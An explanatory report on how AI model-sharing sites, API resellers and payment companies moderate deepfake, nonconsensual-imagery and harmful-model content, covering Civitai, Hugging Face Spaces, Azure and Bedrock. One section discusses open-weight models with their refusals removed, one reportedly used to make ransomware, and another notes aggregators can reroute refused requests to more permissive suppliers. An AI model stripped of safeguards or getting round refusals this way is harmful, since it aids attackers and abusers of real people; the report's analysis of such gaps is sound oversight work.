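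Ghosh and colleagues used changes in the site's terms to date the ban on paid requests to between 17 and 22 August 2024. Users could no longer offer money for a model of an actress, but they could still upload one without being paid. 404 Media's *Civitai Is Banning AI-Generated Incest and Diapers* reported that the next step reduced the rewards for likeness models without removing them.

Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) announced that the site would remove every model or image of a real person, even if it had no sexual content. The ban covered fan art of a film character that showed an actor's face. Civitai cited new laws in the United States and Europe, but it also called the change "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". Its previous payment company had just cut it off, so payments probably influenced the timing more than the laws did.

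The new rule is much easier to apply because moderators only have to decide whether a model depicts a real person, instead of judging how much skin a picture shows or predicting what someone will do with the model. But the site also loses satire, fan art and models that people want of themselves. Civitai said it was working on ways to verify consent, which might let some of these models return.

The ban protects famous people best. Maiberg points out that automated systems would not recognise the faces of people who aren't well known. In 2024 Civitai was already comparing images users submitted to its generator with a database of "known individuals". Such a database would include a film star but not a schoolteacher, and it might not include the mayor of a small town. People outside the database depend on somebody noticing the model and reporting it.

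Civitai gave uploaders "a short period of time" before deleting their models. Users copied many of the models to Hugging Face, where 404 Media found them in July (*Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*).

Hugging Face's policy already banned sexual content made without the consent of the people shown. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* described models whose filenames stated a pornographic purpose, most of which were still available more than a week after 404 Media's report. After Transformer sent Hugging Face a list of links, the company removed only some of the models and did not ban the accounts that had uploaded the most.

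A Hugging Face spokesperson said the company was always working to identify such content and asked people to report any they found. She did not answer when asked whether the company searched for such models itself.

These files were among the easiest to judge, since a keyword scan would have caught a filename that named both an actress and a sexual act. Gorwa and Veale had suggested in 2024 that hosts scan descriptions for keywords and hire staff to look for problem models. Hugging Face may also rely on reports to moderate Spaces, where it runs models for visitors. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) found signs of moderation on only 3% of the Spaces it audited.

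### What people offered to pay for

In 2024, Civitai restricted bounties, its system of paid requests. A user describes the model or picture they want, offers a reward in the site's virtual currency, and gives the reward to one or more entrants. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reported the launch in November 2023 and found at least one bounty for a deepfake of a private person with no significant online presence.

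Ghosh and colleagues collected 4,847 Civitai bounties posted between 15 October 2023 and 30 January 2025. They counted a bounty as explicit if Civitai had rated any of its example images R or higher. They also used a language model to identify requests involving real people from the bounties' text and images, and a human annotator checked each one. The model would not process the most explicit images, so they gave it only the titles and descriptions of explicit bounties.

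They found 323 requests for deepfakes, just under 7% of all bounties. Deepfakes here means depictions of identifiable real people, whether sexual or not. Of these requests, 289 targeted women and 31 targeted men. Actors were by far the largest group of targets.

Only 24 of the 323 requests were explicit, or about 0.5% of all bounties, so the study is poor evidence that people used bounties mainly to order sexual deepfakes. Nearly half of all bounties involved adult content, but very few of those asked for an identifiable person.

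The true number is probably somewhat higher than 24. The language model would have missed a request that identified its target only through an explicit picture, and the researchers could collect only bounties that were still public. The non-explicit label also describes only the request. Most bounties of all kinds asked for LoRAs, and a LoRA requested with modest example pictures can still be used for abuse after it is downloaded.

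Some Civitai bounties involving real people carried a notice that the site allowed only "worksafe" images and non-commercial use. The notice also gave the person depicted, or their lawyer, a way to request removal.

| Type of deepfake request | Number | With the notice | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not explicit | 299 | 85.6% | 43 requests |
| Explicit | 24 | 58.3% | 10 requests |

The notice was missing most often for explicit requests, where it mattered most. The 58.3% figure is rough because there were only 24 such requests. If they were a random sample of a larger number, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 76%. Even 76% is well below 85.6%, so the gap is probably real.

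Ghosh and colleagues could not tell how Civitai decided which bounties received the notice. It may have used detection software or relied on requesters to disclose that the person was real. Relying on disclosure would easily explain the gap, because someone ordering a sexual image of an actress has good reason not to disclose it. Even when a bounty carried the notice, the person depicted still had to discover the page and object.

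Requests for depictions of real people continued after the August 2024 ban, which should have made the notice unnecessary. The study's figures combine requests from before and after the ban, so they don't show how much the ban reduced such requests.

In four cases the requester claimed to be the person depicted or that person's spouse. One made the claim only after other users had questioned the ethics of the request. A host can't check such a claim without identity verification, and Civitai had no process for the supposed spouse to confirm it.

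Bounties were small, with explicit ones of all kinds paying $6.00 on average and the rest $5.30. They totaled about $27,000, not counting extra payments that some requesters arranged in the comments. The most active fifth of deepfake requesters posted 56% of the deepfake requests, so moderators with little time could start by reviewing those accounts.

Hawkins and colleagues counted nearly 35,000 deepfake models on Civitai, about a hundred times the number of deepfake bounties there. The 2024 ban on paid requests therefore left most of the supply in place until the site banned the models themselves.

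### Models that no longer refuse

A ban on depicting real people is fairly concrete, but moderators have a harder time judging language models that no longer refuse harmful requests. Developers train chat models to refuse requests such as writing malware. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can alter it to comply, and many people upload the altered versions.

Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed in July 2026, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The count relies on uploaders' own tags, so it leaves out altered models without such tags and doesn't show how well each alteration worked.

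Hugging Face's policy bans models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without refusals can do some of this, but its maker may not have designed it for that purpose. In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a model without refusals whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations.

The same uploader kept another altered version of the same model on the site, under a name that didn't mention attacks. Other uploaders' models stayed up even though they were openly marketed for attacks, including one whose makers claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

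The case against hosting models with their safeguards removed is that they give dangerous help to people who could not have obtained it otherwise. Stokel-Walker cites a September test in which Anthropic found that a leading open-weight model could write working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request once its restrictions were removed. George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, warned that such abilities were now available to anyone, "regardless of intent". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but considered distributing finished models to everyone to be different.

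Defenders of hosting argue that a model that answers every question is not a weapon. The developer of one removal tool described the result as "an answering machine" and regards the original safeguards as censorship. There is also a security argument, which GitHub's critics made in 2021. People who test their own systems need to write attack code, and a model that refuses to help them is a poor tool. A researcher whose work contributed to the removal technique told Stokel-Walker they felt "a bit torn".

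Deleting such models mostly inconveniences researchers and hobbyists unless many attackers are able to use them but not to alter a model themselves. Nobody seems to have measured how many attackers fit that description. If many do, Woodward's objection is strong, and it will become stronger as open-weight models improve.

If Hugging Face banned models with their refusals removed because they have dangerous abilities, it would have to consider banning the original open-weight models too. Removing refusals mainly changes which requests a model will answer, and the original already has most of the same knowledge.

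A rule about stated purpose is narrower and easier to defend. An uploader can comply by changing the name, as the October case suggests. The rule would still make attack tools harder for beginners to find, and it would spare models altered for other reasons. But Hugging Face would have to apply it to every model advertised for attacks. Those descriptions are public, so the difficulty of judging a model file does not explain why those models remained.

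Stokel-Walker thinks the question matters more since Nvidia, the chip maker and an investor in Hugging Face since 2023, bought the company. Nvidia can easily afford more moderators and the computing needed to test uploads. But it may be reluctant to restrict open models, because people need chips to run them. GitHub's experience in 2021 suggests that Hugging Face may also find it harder to convince users that a removal is about safety if the model competes with Nvidia's or can attack Nvidia's software.

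## Who checks prompts and outputs when a reseller or host runs the model?

A company that runs a model on its own computers can examine every prompt and output, unlike one that only stores the model file. This applies to API resellers, and to Hugging Face when it runs a Space. Contracts mostly determine how closely these companies check.

### The route of one request

Suppose someone uploads a photograph of a colleague to a phone app and asks the app to undress her. The app has no model of its own, so its server sends the photograph and the instruction to an API reseller, along with a key, a secret code that identifies the customer to bill. The reseller runs the model and returns the generated picture to the app's server, which sends it to the phone.

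The app maker is best placed to check, because it knows which user made the request and can refuse before anything leaves its server. The reseller sees the same photograph and instruction, but the only customer it knows is the app maker. The reseller can filter the request, filter the result, keep a copy of both or close the account. The model may also refuse if its developer trained it to, though nobody learns of the attempt unless one of the companies logs it.

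Whether a model's developer sees prompts and outputs depends on who runs the model. Often the reseller runs its own copy, as Microsoft does when it sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud. Those copies are not connected to ChatGPT or anything else OpenAI operates, and Microsoft promises customers that OpenAI cannot see their prompts or outputs. A developer can also run the model itself and leave sign-in and billing to the reseller. The developer then sees every request, but probably knows less than the reseller about who is paying.

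Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells access to many developers' models through a service called Bedrock. ConductAtlas' *Layered Model Provider Acceptable Use Policy*, an entry in a database of companies' terms, records that Bedrock customers must follow each developer's usage policy as well as Amazon's own. AWS may look for breaches of either. Anthropic, Meta and Cohere can each update their policies independently, so an app maker can fall out of compliance without changing anything.

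According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the app maker is responsible for everything its users submit and everything the model returns. The person who wanted the picture of the colleague has agreed only to the app maker's terms. The developer's prohibition applies to that person only if the app maker repeats and enforces it.

### What Microsoft and Amazon do with the request

On Azure, Microsoft applies a content filter to every model it sells directly, except audio models, and checks both the prompt and the result during the request. The filter should catch an instruction to undress someone, because it can detect sexual content without information about who the person is or whether they agreed. It would probably miss the fake picture of the mayor taking an envelope of cash, because it is built around harmful types of content and the picture contains no nudity or violence.

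Microsoft lets all customers adjust how severe content must be before the filter acts, and has a registration process for those who want to modify it further. Some customers have good reasons to loosen the filter, such as a company that needs a model to read abusive messages in order to sort them. But an app maker that hopes to profit from nudification could want the same setting.

After the filter, Microsoft also uses abuse monitoring, which searches a customer's traffic over time for signs of repeated misuse. When it finds them, it may take a sample of prompts and outputs, which AI models review first and Microsoft employees review if necessary. Employees can open only material that the system has flagged or that belongs to a suspicious pattern, and a manager must approve their access. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are also located there.

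A reviewer would probably never see a single picture of one colleague, but might well see hundreds of similar requests from the same app. Except in severe or recurring cases, Microsoft typically gives the customer a chance to explain or fix the problem. A customer that does neither may lose access.

The monitoring tracks activity by the customer's account resources, so it identifies the app but not the person using it. Microsoft has described a separate feature that scores individual end users by how abusive their requests look, but it relies on the app maker sending an identifier for each user. An honest app maker could use those scores to close the offending account, instead of learning only that one of its users is causing trouble.

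Bedrock's automatic block is narrower. AWS scans input and output images for apparent child sexual abuse. If it finds any, it may refuse the request, review the image and report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for such reports. That check doesn't cover a picture of an adult colleague. Her protection depends first on whether the model refuses, and then on any extra filter the app maker has added, which AWS encourages. AWS may also detect the misuse later and email the app maker to ask about it. It can suspend customers for breaking the rules or for not replying.

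For up to 30 days, AWS stores all traffic to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, but for most OpenAI models it stores only traffic that a classifier, an automatic sorting program, has flagged. If the classifier misses a harmful request, AWS can find it later with a better classifier only if it stored all traffic. Storing everything also lets AWS notice when fifty harmless-looking requests add up to something harmful.

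| | Microsoft, models sold directly | Amazon Bedrock |
|---|---|---|
| Filter before the customer gets a result | On by default for sexual and other harmful content; customers can adjust it | Automatic for apparent child sexual abuse; the customer can add others |
| Material stored for abuse checks | Samples for human review, after signs of misuse | Flagged traffic for most OpenAI models; all traffic for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 |
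| Who reviews it | AI models, then Microsoft employees if needed | Software; AWS may also review flagged Claude traffic and suspected child abuse images |
| What the developer receives | No prompts or results | No retained prompts or results |
| How a customer can reduce storage | Apply for modified monitoring | Ask for zero data retention, if eligible |
| Penalties | Slower service, suspension, termination | Suspension from one model or from all of Bedrock |

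Microsoft also tests models that customers have fine-tuned on Azure, meaning trained further on their own examples, for harmful responses. It records only whether the customer may deploy the model. Civitai's staff wanted to run a similar test on uploaded files but lacked the machines. Microsoft can recover the cost of testing from its paying customers, but most people who upload a LoRA to a sharing site pay nothing.

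Neither company's procedure requires it to verify an ordinary app's users. Both look more closely at customers who ask for less monitoring than at those who accept the default.

### What the developer finds out

The arrangement between AWS and Anthropic changed within months. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Bedrock offered it almost at once. Securosis, a security research firm, pointed out that Bedrock customers had to agree to share their data with Anthropic to use the model. AWS warned that the data would leave its security boundary. By October, AWS was storing and checking the traffic itself and had stopped sharing the retained data with developers. Complaints like Securosis's may have contributed to the change.

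Customers have good reason to prefer the later arrangement. A hospital that already trusts AWS with patient records may not want a second company to hold them as well. The drawback is that developers write rules without seeing how people break them. If the photo app's users find a way to make an OpenAI model on Azure undress people, Microsoft has the evidence, but OpenAI would have to retrain the model. A customer banned by OpenAI could also open an account with a reseller that might not know about the ban.

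A reseller could avoid much of this conflict by telling the developer what kind of request gets past the model's refusals, and how often, without passing on customers' text or photographs. Microsoft's and AWS's promises about prompts don't seem to rule this out. AWS's abuse rules mention reports to child-protection authorities but none to developers.

### When customers switch logging off

Customers that don't want Microsoft to store their prompts can apply for modified abuse monitoring if they meet its eligibility criteria. This ends both the storage of prompts for review and the human review itself. Once storage is off, a setting called "ContentLogging" appears with the value "false", so customers can confirm the change.

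With storage switched off, Microsoft's software may still examine prompts and results as they pass through. The company can restrict a customer whose traffic appears to contain severe or recurring abuse, and may also ask that customer to accept human review again. Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate without human reviewers.

Some of the lost accuracy probably harms innocent customers. If a customer sends a million requests a day and the software wrongly flags one in every thousand, that makes 1,000 false alarms a day. A reviewer could read a few dozen stored samples and see that the customer was, say, a clinic discussing anatomy. When nothing is stored, Microsoft has to rely on the flags and the customer's explanation.

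A disposable nudify app is unlikely to benefit from these options, because Microsoft limits them to "managed customers" and AWS directs eligible customers to their account teams. The bigger gap is probably respectable companies whose users misuse the product. A large photo service could have a sound reason to refuse data storage and still have a user who wants to make a fake nude of a colleague.

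AWS is ending zero data retention for the most capable models. Members of its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards programme can use Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention until 31 December 2026. After that, all their traffic may be stored for up to 30 days. AWS plans to let these customers manage the encryption keys and keep the data in their own storage while its software checks for abuse. This would help with the hospital's objection, but a dishonest customer might be able to withdraw the key or delete the evidence.

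### Resellers of resellers

An aggregator adds another company between the app and the company that runs the model. OpenRouter, for example, gives customers one account and one interface for models that many companies run. The aggregator forwards the photo app's request to one of those companies, which runs the model and sends the result back through the aggregator.

When a request comes through an aggregator, the protections described so far apply to the aggregator instead of the customer who sent it. The company running the model sends its warnings and its questions about unusual traffic to the aggregator, because that is the customer it knows. The aggregator then has to work out which of its own customers sent the request.

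Combining customers' traffic also hides patterns of abuse. An aggregator might serve 200 apps that each send 5,000 requests a day, including a nudify app with 1,000 abusive requests. If that app bought access directly, 20% of its account's traffic would be abusive, which monitoring would be unlikely to miss. Through the aggregator, the same requests are 0.1% of a million. The reseller could suspend the whole account, but that would also cut off 199 innocent apps. A better solution is for the aggregator to attach a stable customer identifier to each request, so that the company running the model can block only the abusive app.

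Refusals are another weak point because a filter's refusal often reaches the customer's software as an error message, and aggregators exist partly to handle errors by switching to another supplier. An aggregator that treats a refusal like a breakdown could send the undressing request to the next company on its list, and the most permissive supplier would decide the outcome. An aggregator can prevent this by recognising refusals and not sending those requests to other suppliers.

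An aggregator can also run its own filter before forwarding anything. That would give its customers the same protection whichever supplier answers, but one more company would examine everyone's prompts. A customer who chose an aggregator because it promised not to store anything would also need to trust its suppliers, since each could have its own storage rules.

When resale is illicit, the developer loses even the cooperation it could get from an aggregator. A seller might open accounts under false names or use stolen keys, then charge other people for access. The buyers never accept the developer's rules, and the company running the model doesn't know it has these users. If the seller spreads the traffic across many accounts, each can look like an ordinary small customer.

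The standard warning email works better against stolen keys than against false accounts. An email about a stolen key goes to the real account holder, who can cancel the key and stop paying for a stranger's requests, but an email about a false account goes to the seller. The reseller then has to rely on signs such as linked payment details or sudden changes in volume, and a suspended seller may simply open another account. Stronger identity checks would make that harder, though they would also burden legitimate newcomers.

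### Open-weight models that no developer watches

Developers of closed models can refuse to supply a reseller that enforces their rules badly. Developers of open-weight models have much less leverage over a company that downloads a model and sells access to it, and they cannot see its traffic.

The large clouds treat open-weight models more lightly. AWS's rule on storing flagged traffic covers OpenAI's models except for four open-weight ones. AWS runs both kinds on its own machines and could examine both equally well, so the exemption must be a choice. AWS has a commercial reason for it, since a customer who dislikes monitoring can take an open-weight model elsewhere, which isn't possible with a closed one.

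Microsoft has used its own standards to evaluate the models it sells directly. It says it has not evaluated the other models in its catalogue, which include Anthropic's models and open models from Hugging Face. It advises customers to test any model themselves. When Microsoft hosts one of these other models behind an API, it provides the computers, and the model's own licence governs how the customer may use it. Customers could easily assume that Microsoft has checked a model on Azure when it has only agreed to run it.

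A host can still impose limits, as Civitai found in late 2023. The site's own image generator ran on computers belonging to another company, OctoML. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* reports that Civitai introduced two new moderation methods on the day an investigation of the two companies came out. A new content filter followed, and users who complained about it on Civitai were told to contact OctoML.

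By that Saturday morning Civitai had posted an update saying it had found a possible new supplier and that explicit image generation "could be back as soon as tomorrow". OctoML had power over Civitai because it ran the models, but only until Civitai could move to a competitor. Civitai didn't need any developer's permission to move, because it could run the same open-weight models on anyone's machines.

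### Who is responsible for a Space?

On Azure, Microsoft owns the computers and supplies the filter. A Hugging Face Space divides those roles. A member of the public writes the demo's code, Hugging Face's computers run it, and the model usually comes from someone else. TechRepublic's *Hugging Face Deepfake Tests Raise New Risks for AI Procurement* (2026) warns businesses that the platform, the model's publisher, the application's developer and the company running the model may be four different parties, so approving Hugging Face as a supplier does little to vet any particular Space.

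Some users noticed the problem well before researchers measured it. By September 2025, one had warned in a Hugging Face forum post called *Urgent Community Concern* that Spaces had no strict restrictions on explicit content and that people could misuse photographs of others. Hugging Face's policy already prohibited sexual content made without consent.

In July 2026, AI Forensics published three tests of how well that policy worked. For the first, the researchers collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories of generative task on 25 June, up to 100 per category, and used a language model to search the source code of the nearly 500 that produce images or video for safeguards. About 15 of these Spaces (3%) checked the results, and none checked the user's prompt or uploaded picture. Most of these checks used a component supplied with Stable Diffusion, which returns an error instead of an explicit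 image.

For the second test, the researchers used AI to generate a photograph of a woman who did not exist, then asked each of the models behind the nine top-ranked image-editing Spaces to undress her. They used a plain six-word instruction and did not try to get around safeguards. Seven of the nine models complied. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026).

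In the third test, AI Forensics measured demand by publishing its own image-editing Spaces, which looked like working tools but recorded what people submitted and always returned a generic error message. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 1,081 requests in 33 languages from one week. The numbers below are their percentages multiplied by that total.

| Requests | Share | Approximate number |
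|---|---|---|
| All requests | | 1,081 |
| Sexual requests | 73% of all | 789 |
| Requests to undress or sexualise the person in the uploaded picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Those targeting women | 95% of the 655 | 622 |
| Requests targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |

Only 3.6% of requests concerned a recognisable person such as a celebrity, so a database of famous faces, like the one Civitai has used, would have missed nearly everyone.

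The experiment also reveals a privacy problem. To limit what it collected, AI Forensics logged no accounts or network addresses and told users not to submit personal information. But anyone else who publishes a Space can also record everything people type into it. A stranger who runs the demo could keep the colleague's photograph, even if the demo refuses to undress her.

### How far do the audit's numbers go?

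The 3% figure covers checks in the Spaces' own code. A Space may also be protected by a reseller's filter or by a model that refuses requests, and someone reading the Space's code might not see either. The share of Spaces with some protection is therefore probably higher than 3%. The test of nine models reduces this concern because it examined what the models did, though only for image editing.

It is unclear whether that test ran the models through Spaces. AI Forensics describes prompting the models, while TechRepublic describes the same test as one of Spaces. If the researchers ran the models separately, they would have missed any extra filters in the Spaces. This probably wouldn't change the result much, because few authors added one.

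A language model read the code, so it may have overlooked some checks. Even if it missed half of the Spaces that had a check, the true figure would be 6%, and the great majority would still have none in their code. The sample is a stronger reason for caution. Popular public Spaces matter most for the amount of harm, but they can't represent all 1.5 million on the site, and the audit excluded private Spaces and those with restricted access.

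Another model classified the 1,081 requests. The researchers checked a subset by hand but published no error rate. If one in five of the requests it labeled sexual were not sexual, and it missed no sexual requests, 58% of all the requests would still be sexual.

The 73% is a share of requests rather than users, which is a bigger issue than the classifier's accuracy. AI Forensics deliberately recorded nothing that would identify a user, so nobody knows how many people made the requests. Someone who got the error message might have reworded the request and tried again several times. If people wanting sexual images did that more often than other users, the share of users with sexual aims would be lower than 73%.

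AI Forensics argues that 73% is a lower bound because it did not advertise its Spaces for sexual use. That is reasonable when comparing them with Spaces that do, but less convincing for ordinary image-editing demos, because working demos might attract more people with ordinary editing tasks. The figure can't describe Hugging Face's users in general, many of whom never edit a picture there. Some uploaded pictures may also have shown people who don't exist, and the researchers couldn't tell how many.

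The number of requests involving children is also less certain than it looks. The July report's 6.7% of sexual requests works out to about 4.9% of all requests, or about 53. In August, *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026) gave a figure of up to 4.5% of all queries, or about 49, without explaining the difference. Either way, about fifty requests for child sexual abuse imagery reached a few obscure demos in a week.

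### The reply and the political response

AI Forensics sent its findings to Hugging Face before publication and included some of the company's feedback. A 2026 letter from Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on Congress's Joint Economic Committee, describes Hugging Face's public response, citing WIRED's reporting. The company acknowledged a "gap" in the adoption of safeguards by some developers of image-editing tools and said it was working on the problem, but that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform would not be technically possible.

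Hugging Face owns the computers that run Spaces, its hosted demos, but each Space's author decides how it receives a request and what happens to the request next. One demo may take typed instructions, while another may take a sketch or send everything to an outside service. A single filter for all of them would be very hard to build. Azure doesn't have this difficulty because every customer sends requests in a format that Microsoft defined.

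However, the argument only partly defends the company. AI Forensics also found articles on the site comparing undressing services, and Hugging Face can moderate articles without access to a Space's internal workings. The word "adoption" also suggests that usable safeguards exist and authors leave them out. Hugging Face could require them for image-editing Spaces without filtering the entire platform.

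Hassan wrote to Hugging Face on 30 July and asked for answers by 20 August. She wanted to know what review a Space went through before it became public, how many Spaces the company had identified as capable of making NCII, and how many it had removed. She also asked what had stopped the company from filtering and how people could report that a hosted tool had been used against them. Finally, she asked it to set out the roles of Hugging Face, the Space's operator, the model's developer and any outside service, a division of labour that makes Spaces hard to police.

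France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the police reporting service Pharos and the media regulator Arcom (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*, "Hugging Face faces the problem of AI models"). The Commission said it was examining the findings and pointed to its digital-services and AI laws (Brandstätter, 2026, *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*).

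### Testing a Space without reading users' requests

On 5 August, AI Forensics announced a prototype that tests Spaces automatically. It addresses Hugging Face's objection because it never looks at what users submit. Like an app reviewer, it uses a Space as a customer would and examines the output.

Bouchaud and Faddoul's method checks whether the output is sexual and uses publicly available face-recognition software to compare the face in it with the face in the uploaded photograph. A Space fails if it returns a recognisable, sexualised picture of the person in the photograph. Checking for nudity alone would be a poor test, since people can also make sexual images of fictional characters or of consenting adults.

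Critics of the July report had argued that nobody could moderate Spaces because they contain arbitrary code. Bouchaud and Faddoul replied that 83% of the 55 most "trending" image-editing Spaces use Gradio, an open-source framework for building AI demos. Gradio normally gives each demo a programming interface, so a program can test it without a person clicking through the page. Their prototype found several Spaces on Hugging Face that could undress the person in a picture. They did not publish how many Spaces it tested or its error rate, so the results show that the approach can work but not how well.

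The method's designers acknowledge its limitations. The threshold for a matching face is arbitrary. Ordinary nudity detectors miss images that degrade a clothed person, and some users of the decoy Spaces requested such images. A Space that produces a celebrity's likeness from a name alone has no uploaded face to compare. This last limitation is less serious because 96% of the NCII requests that AI Forensics recorded concerned people who were not public figures.

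As with app review, passing a test is weak evidence, so Hugging Face would need to repeat the tests, especially after updates. It could start with the few dozen image-editing Spaces that most people use, which would take far less work than testing all 1.5 million.

Deciding what to do with Spaces that fail would be harder. If seven of the nine leading models fail, deleting every Space that uses a failing model would remove much of the site's image editing, including tools for restoring old photographs. Hugging Face could instead suspend a Space until its author adds a check on the results and the Space passes a retest. The author would keep the demo, and the person who uploaded the colleague's photograph would get an error message.

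## What happens when payment companies set the rules?

Hugging Face can decide for itself whether to suspend a demo that fails a safety test. A site that charges for generating images has less freedom because it needs a payment company to collect the money, and that company can set its own conditions. In 2025, two large model-sharing sites rewrote their rules to satisfy payment companies, even though those companies never handle model files, prompts or finished pictures.

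### How a card rule reaches a website

Suppose someone pays $10 by card for Buzz, the virtual currency Civitai's users spend on generating images. Civitai's payment processor sends the payment details through a card network such as Visa or Mastercard to the bank that issued the card. If that bank approves the payment, the money goes to the acquiring bank, which collects it for Civitai.

The card network usually has no contract with the website. Its rules bind the banks, and the acquiring bank is responsible for the merchants it brings in. The bank therefore puts the rules in its contract with the processor, the processor puts them in its contract with the site, and the site adds them to its user terms, much as an API reseller passes on its supplier's terms. If a site breaks a rule, the network can fine the acquiring bank, which will try to recover the money from the processor or the site,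 so each company has a reason to be a little stricter than the rule it received.

Payment companies can refuse transactions without a court order. In 2025, Mastercard's published rules prohibited illegal transactions and any others that Mastercard, at its own discretion, thought might damage its goodwill. Processors add their own restrictions. In 2023, Stripe refused to process payments for pornography, strip clubs and online dating services, according to 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn*.

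The small fees payment processors earn give them a reason to be cautious. Stripe's standard fee at the time was 2.9% plus 30 cents, or 59 cents on a $10 payment. Civitai (2025) counted about 29,500 Buzz buyers in April 2025. If each had made one $10 payment at Stripe's rate, the processor would have received about $17,400 that month, before paying the banks and the card network their shares.

A processor can lose far more than that over a bad client. In a September 2026 case unrelated to AI images, Newsroom America reported, Humboldt Merchant Services had to pay $12 million and stop processing payments for high-risk merchants after the US Federal Trade Commission acted against it for facilitating consumer fraud. The $12 million is more than fifty years of the fees in the example.

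### Civitai's spring of 2025

The main evidence for what happened is Civitai's notices to its users, in which it did not name the processor that dropped the site. Civitai wrote in October 2025 that the trouble had begun in January, when payment processors told it to remove all mature content or lose the ability to take payments. Civitai did not remove the content.

In April, Civitai banned depictions of incest, self-harm, hypnosis, guns pointed at people and several fetishes, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Most such pictures are lawful in the United States if they show fictional adults. The same update stopped users from earning money from likenesses of real people.

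Despite these concessions, Civitai announced on 20 May in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) that its card processor would stop serving it that Friday. It encouraged users to buy annual memberships and large packs of Buzz before then. The processor left a day early, on 22 May, without warning. A rush of annual memberships may have hastened its exit, since a processor can be left covering refunds if a merchant fails to deliver what customers have paid for in advance.

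Civitai announced its ban on all models and images of real people in a notice dated the same day. It was already looking for a replacement processor among specialists that accept riskier merchants, and it told users it had to finish the removals that week to prepare for the new partners' service. The ban therefore can't have been an attempt to keep the departing processor.

Some users asked why Civitai didn't reverse the April rules, since the rules had failed to save its card payments. Civitai replied that specialist processors had required those rules before they would start talks.

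### Processors or legislation?

Civitai gave different reasons for different changes, and sometimes gave both kinds at once.

| Change | What Civitai attributed to payment companies | What it attributed to law or politics |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025: banned themes, no earnings from real people's likenesses | New content categories to meet processors' needs | Scrutiny from regulators and legislators |
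| 22 May: loss of card payments | Some payment companies' policy of treating AI sites with mature content as high risk | Nothing |
| 22 May: ban on all real-person content | A condition for continuing talks with new payment partners | The US Take It Down Act and the EU's AI Act |
| October 2025: free Buzz restricted to non-sexual images | A requirement for taking cards safely | Nothing |

The reason given for the April themes in the table's middle column comes from *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025), a November post on Civitai. In April, Civitai had talked more vaguely about scrutiny from regulators, legislators and the public.

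The laws do not explain the May ban well. Ding and colleagues summarise the Take It Down Act as requiring the removal of reported intimate images, but Civitai banned even a fully clothed likeness of a film star. No law required that by the end of the week, but the payment partners did set a deadline, and Civitai needed them to earn money again.

The two causes aren't independent, though. A new law on intimate images might make a payment processor's lawyers nervous about a site with thousands of AI models of actresses. The law could then have affected Civitai through its payment partners without applying directly to most of what the site removed.

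Civitai had annoyed its users, so it also had an interest in blaming a bank. In its notice about card payments, it insisted that users had done nothing to cause the cutoff. Maiberg attributes part of the pressure to 404 Media's own reporting on Civitai. The processor may well have acted because of that coverage, but its account is missing.

### Living without card payments

In May, Civitai expected to accept cryptocurrency within a week, bank transfers from American customers a week later and cards again the following month. Card payments took almost five months to return, and in the meantime Civitai relied on gift cards and cryptocurrency. The number of monthly Buzz buyers fell 53%, from about 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. Revenue may have fallen by less, since some regular customers had probably paid for a year in May and didn't need to buy again.

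Civitai began accepting cards again in October 2025 on Civitai Green, a separate site without mature content, where Stripe handles the payments. The main site kept its mature content, and users had to pay for sexual images with a different kind of Buzz. Civitai's two explanations of how it persuaded Stripe are hard to reconcile. In October it wrote that processors were nervous about open model sharing however good the safety measures were, and that it had decided to stop asking for permission. In November it credited its moderation system, which let payment companies see how closely it controlled content. The moderation may have helped, but Civitai would probably have had to remove mature content from the site that takes cards anyway.

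Under the new rules, users could no longer spend free Buzz on sexual images, but they could still spend it on training LoRAs, which Civitai classed as safe for work. A finished LoRA can be downloaded and used to make sexual or non-sexual images, so a payment rule written for images fits a model poorly.

By late 2026, Civitai ran a main site without mature content and a second site for the rest. Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026) describe a November feature that lets an uploader give one model a different title, description and cover image on each site. Civitai checks the main site's listing for mature content, but both sites share the model's file, downloads and reviews. A payment company that inspects the main site would see an acceptable listing for a model that people use for sexual images on the other. This is probably all the company wants, because its name appears only at the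 main site's checkout.

Tensor.Art, another model-sharing site, faced the same pressure in July 2025. *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* (Maiberg, 2025) reported that many of Civitai's users had moved their models there after the May ban, helped by a feature that imported them directly. Tensor.Art announced that it would restrict sexual content and depictions of real celebrities within 72 hours, and switched off the import feature. It blamed "mandatory requirements from credit card organizations and regulatory authorities" and the earlier controversy over real people on Civitai.

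Tensor.Art called the restrictions temporary and said it was looking for compliant ways to restore the hidden content. It described the restrictions as necessary for creators to keep earning, and it announced no new way of making money. Civitai had instead kept most of its adult content and gone without card payments for months.

### The letters of August 2025

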